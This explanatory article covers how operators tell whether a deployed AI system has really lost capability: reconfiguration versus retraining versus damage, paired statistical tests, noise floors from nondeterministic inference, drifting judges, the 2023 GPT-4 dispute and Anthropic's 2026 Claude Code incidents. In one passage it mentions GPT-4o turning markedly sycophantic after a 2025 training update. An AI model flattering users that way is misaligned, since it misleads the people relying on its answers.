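# Why a deployed AI system suddenly loses capability, and how operators can find the cause

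## What a deployed AI system consists of and what can change in it

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the machines and software through which people use it. The system can lose capability from one day to the next if its weights change. Weights are the numbers learned in training that, together with the architecture, determine what the model computes. A fault can corrupt them, or the developer can alter them by training the model further. The cause may also lie outside the weights, in the settings, instructions and software around the model. These causes need different repairs but can look alike from the outside.

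In an invented example, a software company sells a coding assistant built on a large language model, which writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. The company rents the model from a provider and runs the assistant every morning on the same 500 programming tasks, each with an automatic grader. On Monday the assistant passes 425 tasks, or 85%. On Tuesday it passes 405, or 81%. The company's code uses the same model name on both days. The drop of 20 tasks might be due to chance, which statistical tests can assess, but this example assumes the loss is real.

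### The path of one request

One of the 500 tasks asks for a fix to a date parser that fails on leap years. The task goes first to the harness, the product code around the model. The harness puts a system prompt in front of the task, with standing instructions from the company, such as a rule to run the existing tests before proposing a fix. It also adds the conversation so far, the files that look relevant, and descriptions of the tools the model may call. All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. If it doesn't fit, the harness cuts or summarizes some of it. If the harness cuts the file with the leap-year rule, the assistant will probably fail the task even though the model is working properly.

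The harness also sets the model name and the reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate working the model writes before its final answer. *Model configuration*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, shows how easily these settings can change. In June 2026, the short name `opus` selected Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service, Opus 4.7 on the Claude Platform on AWS, and Opus 4.6 on three other cloud services. The default effort was "xhigh" for Opus 4.7 and "high" for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, and the same label meant different amounts of effort on different models. Claude Code could also switch from Opus to Sonnet, a less capable model, once a user passed a usage threshold. None of these changes alters a checkpoint, the saved file or files that hold one exact version of the weights.

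The provider deploys the finished package to an endpoint, the named address where software can reach the model. A router there chooses which machines handle each request, and a large provider may run one model on several kinds of chip at once. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the components typically behind a public model name: weights, one or more system prompts, a document retrieval pipeline, classifiers that screen for misuse, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The provider's systems assemble this combination only when a request arrives.

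The chosen machines run the serving stack, the hardware and software that load the weights and turn requests into output. The stack cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed list. It runs those numbers through the weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions, and out comes one score, called a logit, for every token in the list. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

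$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. If the only candidates are three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 87%, 12% and just under 2% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, serving software usually picks the most probable token every time. Otherwise it draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. Some providers also return each token's log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

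Numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number, matters because the scores can be very close together. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so logits of 5.00 and 5.01 both become 5 and tie. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can differ between chips and between software versions. If one token changes, the model computes every later token from different text, and a correct program can become an incorrect one.

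For a coding assistant, the path is a loop. If the model outputs a request to run the tests, for example, the harness runs them, appends the result and sends everything back to the endpoint. A task can take dozens of rounds, and a small fault anywhere along the path could make the task fail in any of them.

### Damage, retraining and reconfiguration

We can sort the possible causes of Tuesday's result by which layer changed and whether anyone intended the change. Damage is an unintended corruption of the stored weights or of the computation run on them, such as when a failing chip multiplies incorrectly. Retraining is any further training that changes the weights, including fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on selected examples) and training meant to remove an ability. Reconfiguration is a change to settings, prompts, routing, numerical precision or harness without further training.

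| Layer that changed | Someone intended the change | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining, or reconfiguration if the provider only stored the same numbers more coarsely | Damage |
| Computation run on the weights | Reconfiguration, such as a switch to lower precision | Damage |
| Settings, prompts, routing, harness | Reconfiguration | Reconfiguration by mistake, such as an overwritten settings file |

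A change counts as intentional here if it was made on purpose, even if its effect was not intended. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly sycophantic after a training update. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that OpenAI rolled the update back within four days. OpenAI meant to make the update, so the cause was retraining, whether or not anyone wanted the sycophancy.

This rule is harder to apply when a deliberate settings change contains a bug. Suppose an engineer raises the number of files that the harness may attach, and a bug in the code makes it leave out the longest one. The engineer intended the edit and the arithmetic is still correct, so this is reconfiguration. But if a new release of the serving software adds numbers wrongly for certain inputs, the stack no longer computes what the weights and settings specify. That is damage to the computation, even though it arrived in a planned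 update. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites bugs of both kinds at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests and a fault that put stray characters into the output. The distinction matters more for finding the cause than for fixing it, since rolling back the update fixes either kind.

A quantized copy of a checkpoint is also hard to classify, because its stored numbers differ from the original's. Quantization means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. If the available values lie 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Billions of other weights are rounded in a similar way, so a comparison of the two files would show a mismatch almost everywhere. The copy counts as reconfiguration because somebody chose the coarser format and nobody trained the model. Some developers do train a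 model further so that it tolerates the rounding, which is retraining, and a faulty conversion program that scrambles part of the file causes damage.

A dated model name can also be redirected to a different model. On 6 May 2025, Kilpatrick (2025) announced in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* a new version of Google's model, labelled 05-06, and said that the previous version, 03-25, now pointed to it. In the Google developer forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted the record of a request for 03-25 with metadata that listed 05-06. Google changed the routing deliberately, so the event was a reconfiguration, and pointing the name back at the March checkpoint would have reversed it. But any difference in ability between the two versions must come from how Google trained them, so an investigator who records only "reconfiguration" has explained when the drop happened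 but not why the newer version performs differently.

The posted record also shows two layers interacting. It lists 8,920 tokens in the prompt and 17,112 in total, which leaves 8,192 for the output, a number the developer recognized as the output limit. Apparently the newer model's longer reasoning had used up that limit, so the application failed even though its owner hadn't changed the setting. Other posters complained of weaker reasoning, but they offered impressions rather than controlled comparisons.

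### A changing workload

Performance can also fall when the system stays the same but the requests it receives change. Suppose an assistant solves 90% of requests about Python and 60% of requests about Rust. With nine Python requests for every Rust request, it solves 87% overall. If the mix shifts over some months to six Python requests for every four Rust requests, the overall rate drops to 78%, even though the success rate for each language is unchanged.

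*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies silent provider updates, shifts in users' inputs and the gradual lengthening of prompts as model drift. This grouping suits a customer who knows only that the answers have got worse. It is less useful for finding the cause, because the provider is responsible for a silent update but can do little about a shift in inputs, such as when a customer hires Rust programmers. The paper also gives little evidence of how common each cause is, since Bajaj tested the scheme on 50 incidents, of which 14 were synthetic composites.

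How quickly performance falls is a reasonable first clue to whether the workload or the system changed, because workloads tend to drift while updates arrive all at once. But a large new customer can change the workload overnight, so a fixed set of tests is more reliable. If the score on those tests holds steady while users' success rate falls, the workload has probably changed. The company in the invented case ran the same 500 tasks on both days, so a changing workload cannot explain the fall from 85% to 81%.

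### What an unchanged model name leaves open

Providers have different rules for which model names refer to a snapshot, a dated model version that the provider says will stay the same, although software developers often take a date in the name as the sign of one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an undated name from the Claude 4.6 generation onward, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, refers to one fixed version, whereas the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Google states that its stable models "usually don't change" and that it gives two weeks' notice before changing the model behind a "latest" name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, describes snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but lists only the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Google's 03-25 name came to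 point to a different model even though it had a date. According to a reply in the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, the 05-06 name was later redirected too, to `gemini-2.5-pro`.

Even when a model's name fixes its weights, most other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic says that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic in its own service can change while the name stays the same, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave oddly. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own systems, and it gives no figures to support it.

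Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each, from one account, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random draw). With each answer OpenAI returned a "system fingerprint", a code that it describes as identifying the configuration behind the response. If each dated name led to one configuration, it should have returned one code. The four dated names returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and the most common code covered no more than 18.8% of the answers on any of the six names. Because the researchers kept their own setup constant, the variation came from OpenAI's side. The study is good evidence of frequent change, but it provides no evidence of lost capability because it did not measure whether answers under one code were worse than under another. OpenAI also has not published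 exactly what the code depends on, which makes it harder to say how much the variation matters.

Changes in the output itself are found less often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Behaviour can still change considerably under one name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

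### Who can see what

A developer that serves its own model has the most evidence to work with. It holds the training records, the checkpoints, the routing rules and the logs of individual machines. If it has kept them in order, it can load Monday's checkpoint into Monday's software and run the 500 tasks again. But it normally doesn't have the customer's harness, so it may see a longer prompt arrive on Tuesday without knowing that a programmer at the customer's company had changed the template.

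A company that hosts an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can compare its files with the published ones and inspect its own hardware and settings. But it has no training records, so if the developer's new release is worse at some task, the host can establish only that it is worse, not why. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that customers of such hosts cannot tell whether they are getting the original model, a quantized copy or a distilled one, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

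A customer with only an endpoint sees the outputs, whatever metadata the provider returns, and the public documentation. Because the customer controls its own harness, the company in the invented case can check whether its system prompt, tools, file selection or effort setting changed between Monday and Tuesday, and can rerun the old version if it kept it. Beyond the endpoint, according to Chishti and colleagues, a customer has trouble distinguishing the effects of updated weights, altered safety policies, changes in the serving system and ordinary randomness. In a small trial, they put 25 prompts by hand to several Claude models through the public web interface, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a silent change in the infrastructure, but with so few runs, chance would explain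 the failure just as well.

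## Telling a real loss of capability from a faulty measurement

In the invented case, the coding assistant passed 425 of 500 tasks on Monday and 405 on Tuesday. Before looking for a cause, the company would have to check that the loss is real, which the example has so far assumed. Scores vary by chance even when nothing has changed. Graders can also change, and a model can keep an ability but start to answer in a form that the test marks as wrong.

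### Comparing the runs task by task

The simplest check treats the two days as separate samples of 500 tasks each. The pass rates are 85% and 81%, which average 83%. If the true rate was 83% on both days, the difference between the samples has a standard error, or typical chance variation, of

$$\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.17 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)} \approx 0.024$$

The drop of 4 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time, so the result is inconclusive by the usual 5% threshold.

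But this calculation ignores the fact that the assistant attempted the same 500 tasks on both days. Suppose the company lines up the grades and finds that 30 tasks went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right:

| | Right on Tuesday | Wrong on Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on Monday | 395 | 30 | 425 |
| Wrong on Monday | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

The 460 tasks that kept the same grade contribute nothing to the drop. The other 40 are flips, meaning test items whose grade changes between right and wrong from one run to another. If the system hadn't changed, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 1947 the statistician McNemar published a test that uses only the number of newly wrong items, $b$, and the number of newly right ones, $c$:

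$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.2$$

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact test for checking whether a model has degraded. For this drop, the test computes the probability of at least 30 heads in 40 fair tosses, which is about 0.001, so a drop this large would be very unlikely by chance.

Pairing helps because tasks differ so much in difficulty. Two separate samples might differ just because one contained more hard tasks, and the unpaired test allows for that. Using the same tasks on both days removes this source of variation. If Tuesday's results had nothing to do with Monday's, about 81 tasks would have gone from right to wrong and 61 from wrong to right. The net loss would still be 20, but z would be 20 divided by the square root of 142, or 1.7, the same as in the unpaired test.

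Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the scores as independent overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison, where accuracy is around 50% and 10% of items flip. They also applied the paired test to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a quantized attention computation. Its accuracy had fallen by only 0.79%, but the probability of such a result by chance was about 0.00002.

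Some researchers recommend removing test items that are unlikely to flip between pass and fail, since these cost money to run and add little to the test. On one large benchmark, they were able to drop almost half the questions and keep most of those that flipped. This works well for small numerical changes, which mostly affect borderline items. It is riskier when the fault is unknown, because a broken tool in the harness might make the assistant fail tasks it had always passed, and those tasks could be among the items removed.

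Even a paired test can miss a small loss. If the test has 500 tasks and results flip on 8% of them, the company has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points. It would need about 5,000 tasks to detect a 1-point loss as reliably.

The coin-toss model also assumes that tasks flip independently. If 12 of the 30 newly failing tasks download the same package, and the package server was down on Tuesday morning, those 12 flips count as one event. The company should look for such clusters before it trusts the calculation. Because it runs the comparison every day, an unchanged system would set off a false alarm roughly every 20 mornings at a 5% threshold, but would produce a result as extreme as 30 against 10 only about once in two and a half years.

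### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

Some of the 40 flips probably weren't caused by any change. Random sampling can cause flips at higher temperatures, and answers usually vary even at a temperature of 0.

The reason is that computers round their results, and the order in which a server adds numbers can change. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A language model's sums are much longer, and the order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, called kernels, split a sum differently for a small batch than for a large one. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of a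 result, even though no data passes between the requests.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that batch size can change the result of a calculation. One row multiplied alone gave a different result from the same row multiplied as part of a batch of 2,048. Many engineers had blamed inconsistent model outputs on the chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The paper showed that this was mostly wrong, since the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave identical bits every time.

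The lab then asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

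The lab also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. The kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model. Later that month LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described how SGLang, a widely used serving engine, had built on the lab's work. But a customer who rents a model cannot install such kernels and has to treat the variation as part of the measurement.

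Long answers vary the most between runs, because each token is another chance for a near-tie between candidate tokens to be resolved differently. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports item-level noise of 0.7% to 1.5% on short classification tasks, but 9.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models solve in several written steps. Accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% across runs with the same model and starting instruction.

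### Measuring the noise floor

The rate of flips between runs of an unchanged system is its noise floor. Operators need this figure to interpret the number of flips after an update. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured it for one model, Qwen3 4B Instruct, on the serving engine vLLM. Each run covered 3,380 items from five benchmarks of maths, general knowledge and programming, at a temperature of 0.

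Rane ran the reference configuration five times, restarting the engine for each run. He sent the requests in the standard order in three runs and shuffled them in the other two. He then changed one serving feature at a time. Seven of the nine changes would not affect the output if arithmetic had no rounding; one, for example, reuses stored work when two prompts begin the same way. The other two lower the precision by storing either the weights or the cache (the engine's intermediate results for the text so far) in 8-bit numbers. Rane then repeated the whole experiment with batch-invariant kernels.

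| Change | Grades flipped, ordinary kernels | Change in accuracy (points), ordinary kernels | Grades flipped, batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart only | 1.38% | Reference | 0% |
| Requests reordered | 1.72% | +0.22 | 0% |
| Seven "exact" features | 1.47% to 1.78% | −0.23 to +0.42 | 0% |
| 8-bit cache | 3.36% | +0.13 | 3.91% |
| 8-bit weights | 3.38% | −0.29 | 3.43% |

With ordinary kernels, turning on an "exact" feature flipped about as many grades as shuffling the requests did. The 8-bit cache flipped about twice as many, but accuracy barely changed because the flips nearly cancelled out. Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 items became right and 61 became wrong. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed the change. With batch-invariant kernels, shuffling the requests flipped no grades, so every remaining flip came from the cache's lower precision.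 Those kernels slowed the model by only about 4% in this setup, but that figure is rough because other jobs were using the same chip.

A noise floor estimated from only one pair of runs may be inaccurate. The number of flipped items between any two of Rane's three plain restarts ranged from 25 to 62. When he tested one restart against a floor taken from the other two, it failed his acceptance rule, although nothing about the system had changed. He had predicted that it would pass. He recommends using at least three reference runs and reordering the requests in some of them, since real traffic never arrives in the same order twice.

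Rane, an independent researcher, tested one small model on one version of one engine, using a single consumer graphics card. He ran each altered configuration only once per type of kernel. His percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for a large hosted model. He expects live traffic to raise the floor further, because arrival times and request lengths vary as well as order.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) supports the general pattern with tests on two larger models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, that choose one option from a fixed list. Restarts and changes of engine, batch size or kernel changed 0% to 0.92% of 2,400 decisions, while storing the weights in 4-bit formats changed 3.5% to 5.8%. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model had a net loss of six correct answers, even though 436 answers had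 got worse. The noise floor, the rate of changes that occur without quantization, also depended on the software, since llama.cpp reproduced every result exactly after a restart and vLLM usually did not.

The company in the invented case found flips on 8% of its tasks. Rane found that reordering requests flipped 1.72% overall, but about 6% on the hardest maths problems, which need long derivations. The coding assistant's tasks can take dozens of rounds, so the overall rate is not a fair comparison. The assistant could quite possibly show 8% flips with no change to the system, and the company should run the unchanged system several times to find out.

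Evidence of a loss comes from the direction of the flips. Noise should make about as many tasks better as worse, however many it flips, so a split of 30 worse to 10 better would be suspicious even with a noise floor of 8%. A split of 20 to 20 would give no evidence of a loss. If the floor were only 2%, though, that even split would be good evidence that the system had changed, and some users might find their own requests among the 20 that got worse.

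### When the grader changes

A paired test compares grades, so a lower score could come from either a worse assistant or a stricter grader. The company's grader runs each proposed fix against a set of tests. A new version of the testing library might reject code that the old one accepted, or a slow grading machine might stop programs before they finish. The risk is greater when another language model does the grading, because a provider can update that model without notice, just as it can update the assistant.

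If the company has kept Monday's answers, it can grade them again with Tuesday's grader. A stable grader will give the same marks as before, as Rane's did for all 10,140 outputs he rescored. If Monday's answers now score 405 as well, the assistant probably hasn't changed. If the grader is imperfect, human labels also help, because they show whether the old or new marks were closer to the truth.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous monitor. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, called anchors. The judge then rescores an anchor at regular intervals while it scores new output from the system. The anchors never change, so a worse system cannot affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge itself must have changed.

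The monitor tracks evidence as if it were the money held by a gambler who keeps betting that the gap has moved. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100. Li's main test used ten kinds of bet, one for each direction of change in each of five scoring criteria, and raised an alarm if any of them reached 100 times its stake. This kept the total risk of a false alarm below 10%, however often anyone looked at the results.

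Li compared the monitor with the common practice of recomputing an ordinary z-test on a rolling window each time a new score arrives. On streams of assistant responses in which nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams, because it had hundreds of chances to cross its 5% threshold. Li's monitor raised one on 3%.

In one of two tests that used real changes to a judge, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every fifth item, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the system monitor checked only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

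The harder test used the same judge with a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered scores and made the system appear to get worse. The monitor attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly to the system in the other 10. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores more, and the monitor made no mistakes.

The number of anchors matters a great deal. With 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 items, Li's monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. The alarm for the system went off before enough evidence about the judge had built up.

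Even when the diagnosis is a changed judge, the system may also have gotten worse. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, Li had made the system worse too. Under his rule, "judge" is still the correct answer in those runs, because a changed judge makes the other alarm unreliable. An operator who gets that answer still has to restore or recalibrate the judge and then score the system again.

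### Changed behaviour mistaken for lost capability: GPT-4 in 2023

Even when the grader is stable and the drop is large and statistically significant, a test can measure something other than the ability it is named for. The best-known example is a July 2023 dispute about GPT-4, and although the models involved are long out of date, the mistake is still easy to make.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June. Both models also made more formatting mistakes in their code in June. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

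The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the 500 numbers in the test were all prime. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, though neither can do the task. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that GPT-4's default guess had changed from nearly always "prime" in the March version to nearly always "composite" in the June version.

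The code test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the whole reply would run as a program, and the June version had started to add text around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. A revised version of the study did, and found that the June version's code was better on this test. With the extra text removed, the share of GPT-4's replies that passed rose from 52% to 70%, although the share that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%.

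The revised study included composite numbers as well as primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This seems to contradict the reply's claim that all the versions were equally bad at the task. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts, whereas the revised study included numbers such as 16,450, which is obviously even. The March version could apparently rule out easy composites when it worked through the steps, but it couldn't do the full calculation.

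Another test in the revised study asked GPT-4 to count "happy numbers", which takes a lot of simple arithmetic. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that request, it was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version had largely stopped writing out its working when asked, and its average reply had shrunk from about 2,160 characters to 10. These results fit a change in how the model responded to one instruction better than they fit a loss of arithmetic ability. They don't prove that the old ability was intact, since nobody showed a prompt that brought it back. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later concluded that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit it.

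Either kind of change can break an operator's product. If the coding assistant began to wrap its fixes in extra text that the harness couldn't read, the drop from 425 to 405 would reflect worse results for the company's customers. But the repair would be a small change to the harness, and a new model might not help. The company can check for this by reading the 30 newly failing answers, removing any stray formatting and grading them again. It can also rerun those tasks with a reworded prompt. Any yes-or-no test should include some questions whose correct answer is yes and some whose correct answer is no.

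### How much user complaints prove

People had been complaining about GPT-4 for a couple of months before the study appeared, and many took it as confirmation. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that Zou, a co-author of the study, thought this interpretation was too simple and said it was very hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

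Operators have good reasons to distrust user complaints that a system has got worse. The software developer Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Users also tend to make harder requests as they come to rely on a tool. Few keep their old prompts and answers, so they compare today's failures with what they remember. Satisfied users rarely post, and once a rumour of decline is spreading, people may blame the supposed decline for failures they would have ignored a month earlier.

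But in some later incidents, including several at Anthropic in 2025, users' reports proved right. There are statistical reasons why users may notice a fault first. Suppose a fault ruins 1% of requests. A test of 500 tasks would show about five failures, too few to distinguish from noise. A service with a million requests a day would have 10,000, and if they all affected the same customers, the breakdown would be obvious to them. Users also send very long conversations, rare languages and odd combinations of tools that a fixed test set may not contain. An average can also hide what individual users see, as in the case where 436 answers got worse but the net loss was six.

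The total number of complaints is weak evidence, because it rises with publicity as well as with faults, but their pattern is more useful. A slow increase over months fits users' growing familiarity with the system, while a jump on one day, before any news story, suggests that something changed. Complaints that cluster around one feature, region or type of request are stronger evidence still, because a general change of mood wouldn't produce such clusters. The most useful report includes the exact request, the time, and an older answer to the same request.

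A company can turn users' reports of failed requests into a paired test by running each request several times on both the old version and the new one, using fresh answers from each. It should also include similar requests that nobody complained about. People report requests that failed, and some of those failures were bad luck, so some would succeed on a rerun even if nobody had fixed anything. If the company no longer has access to the old version, it can still confirm that the reported requests fail today, but it can't show that they ever worked reliably.

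## Reconfiguration: the same weights under different settings

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that the tool had become worse at programming. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes it had made around the models. It found no fault in the service that runs the models, and customers who used its API directly were unaffected. The case is unusually well documented because one group of users had published an analysis of its own logs three weeks before Anthropic's report.

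### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code sends a reasoning effort setting with every request. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users then found that the model reasoned so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used up their token allowance. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much less delay on most tasks, and the company accepted the trade-off. It told users about the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April it returned the default to high and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Some users may have waited longer for the return to high, since VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* (2026) reports that the changelog entry for that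 day lists only business plans, cloud platforms and customers with API keys.

The change of 26 March involved a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model receives the reasons for past edits at each round. Anthropic also caches the model's intermediate results for a recent conversation and reuses them when the next request starts with the same text. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the cache was gone and the service had to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts an extreme case, described by Claude Code's lead, Boris Cherny, in which this meant processing 900,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back.

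After the first deletion, each later request in the session made the service delete all but the latest block of reasoning. Suppose the model has worked out that it must not change a date function because the billing code depends on it. The user returns from lunch and asks for another fix. A few tool calls later, that reasoning is missing from the text, and the model may well edit the function. The deletions also left the text out of step with the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' allowances ran out so quickly.

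This bug affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the tool daily. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to how reasoning was displayed also made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

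Idle sessions, which Anthropic called a "corner case", were normal for some heavy users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. If a daily test like the invented company's 500 tasks starts each task in a new session, it will never trigger this bug, no matter how many tasks it includes.

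On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. The company says this makes the model better at hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten the output, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

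Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from the new prompt. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit made the code worse. A likely reason is that the model does some of its reasoning in the text between tool calls, so a plan or check it leaves out can't guide the next edit. GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers fell in a similar way when it stopped writing out its steps.

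### Why the changes looked like one decline

The three changes started and ended on different days and affected different people:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in force | Who could be affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Medium effort | Users of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 who kept the default |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium effort and the caching bug | The same users, and anyone who returned to an idle session |
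| 7 to 9 April | Caching bug | Anyone who returned to an idle session |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three | Perhaps users with an old version or an old default |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limit | Users of all three models |

A programmer who had set the effort to high and always worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague on the default setting who left sessions open would have seen a decline on 4 March and another on 26 March. The two would have reported different start dates and different symptoms. Anthropic writes that the combined result looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and that it couldn't at first distinguish the early reports from the usual variation in feedback.

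The overlap also makes it risky to judge a repair by whether complaints stop. The caching bug was still active when Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, so an engineer who saw complaints continue might have wrongly concluded that the lower effort setting wasn't a cause.

Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of the tool, a step OpenAI took in the investigation that *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes.

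### The Laurenzo audit

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed a complaint on GitHub that Claude Code could no longer do complex engineering. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis. He posted the full text under the username benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and noted that Claude had written it from his logs. The logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

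| Measure | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These counts describe how the model worked, so they are more informative than a general impression of decline. An agent that edits files it hasn't read will probably break the surrounding code more often. But the counts don't measure how many tasks succeeded, and by themselves they don't establish what caused the change.

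Laurenzo and Vanik blamed shorter reasoning. Anthropic began hiding the reasoning text in early March, so the audit estimated its length from the length of a coded signature stored with each block. Where the logs held both the text and the signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month and 560 in the first days of March.

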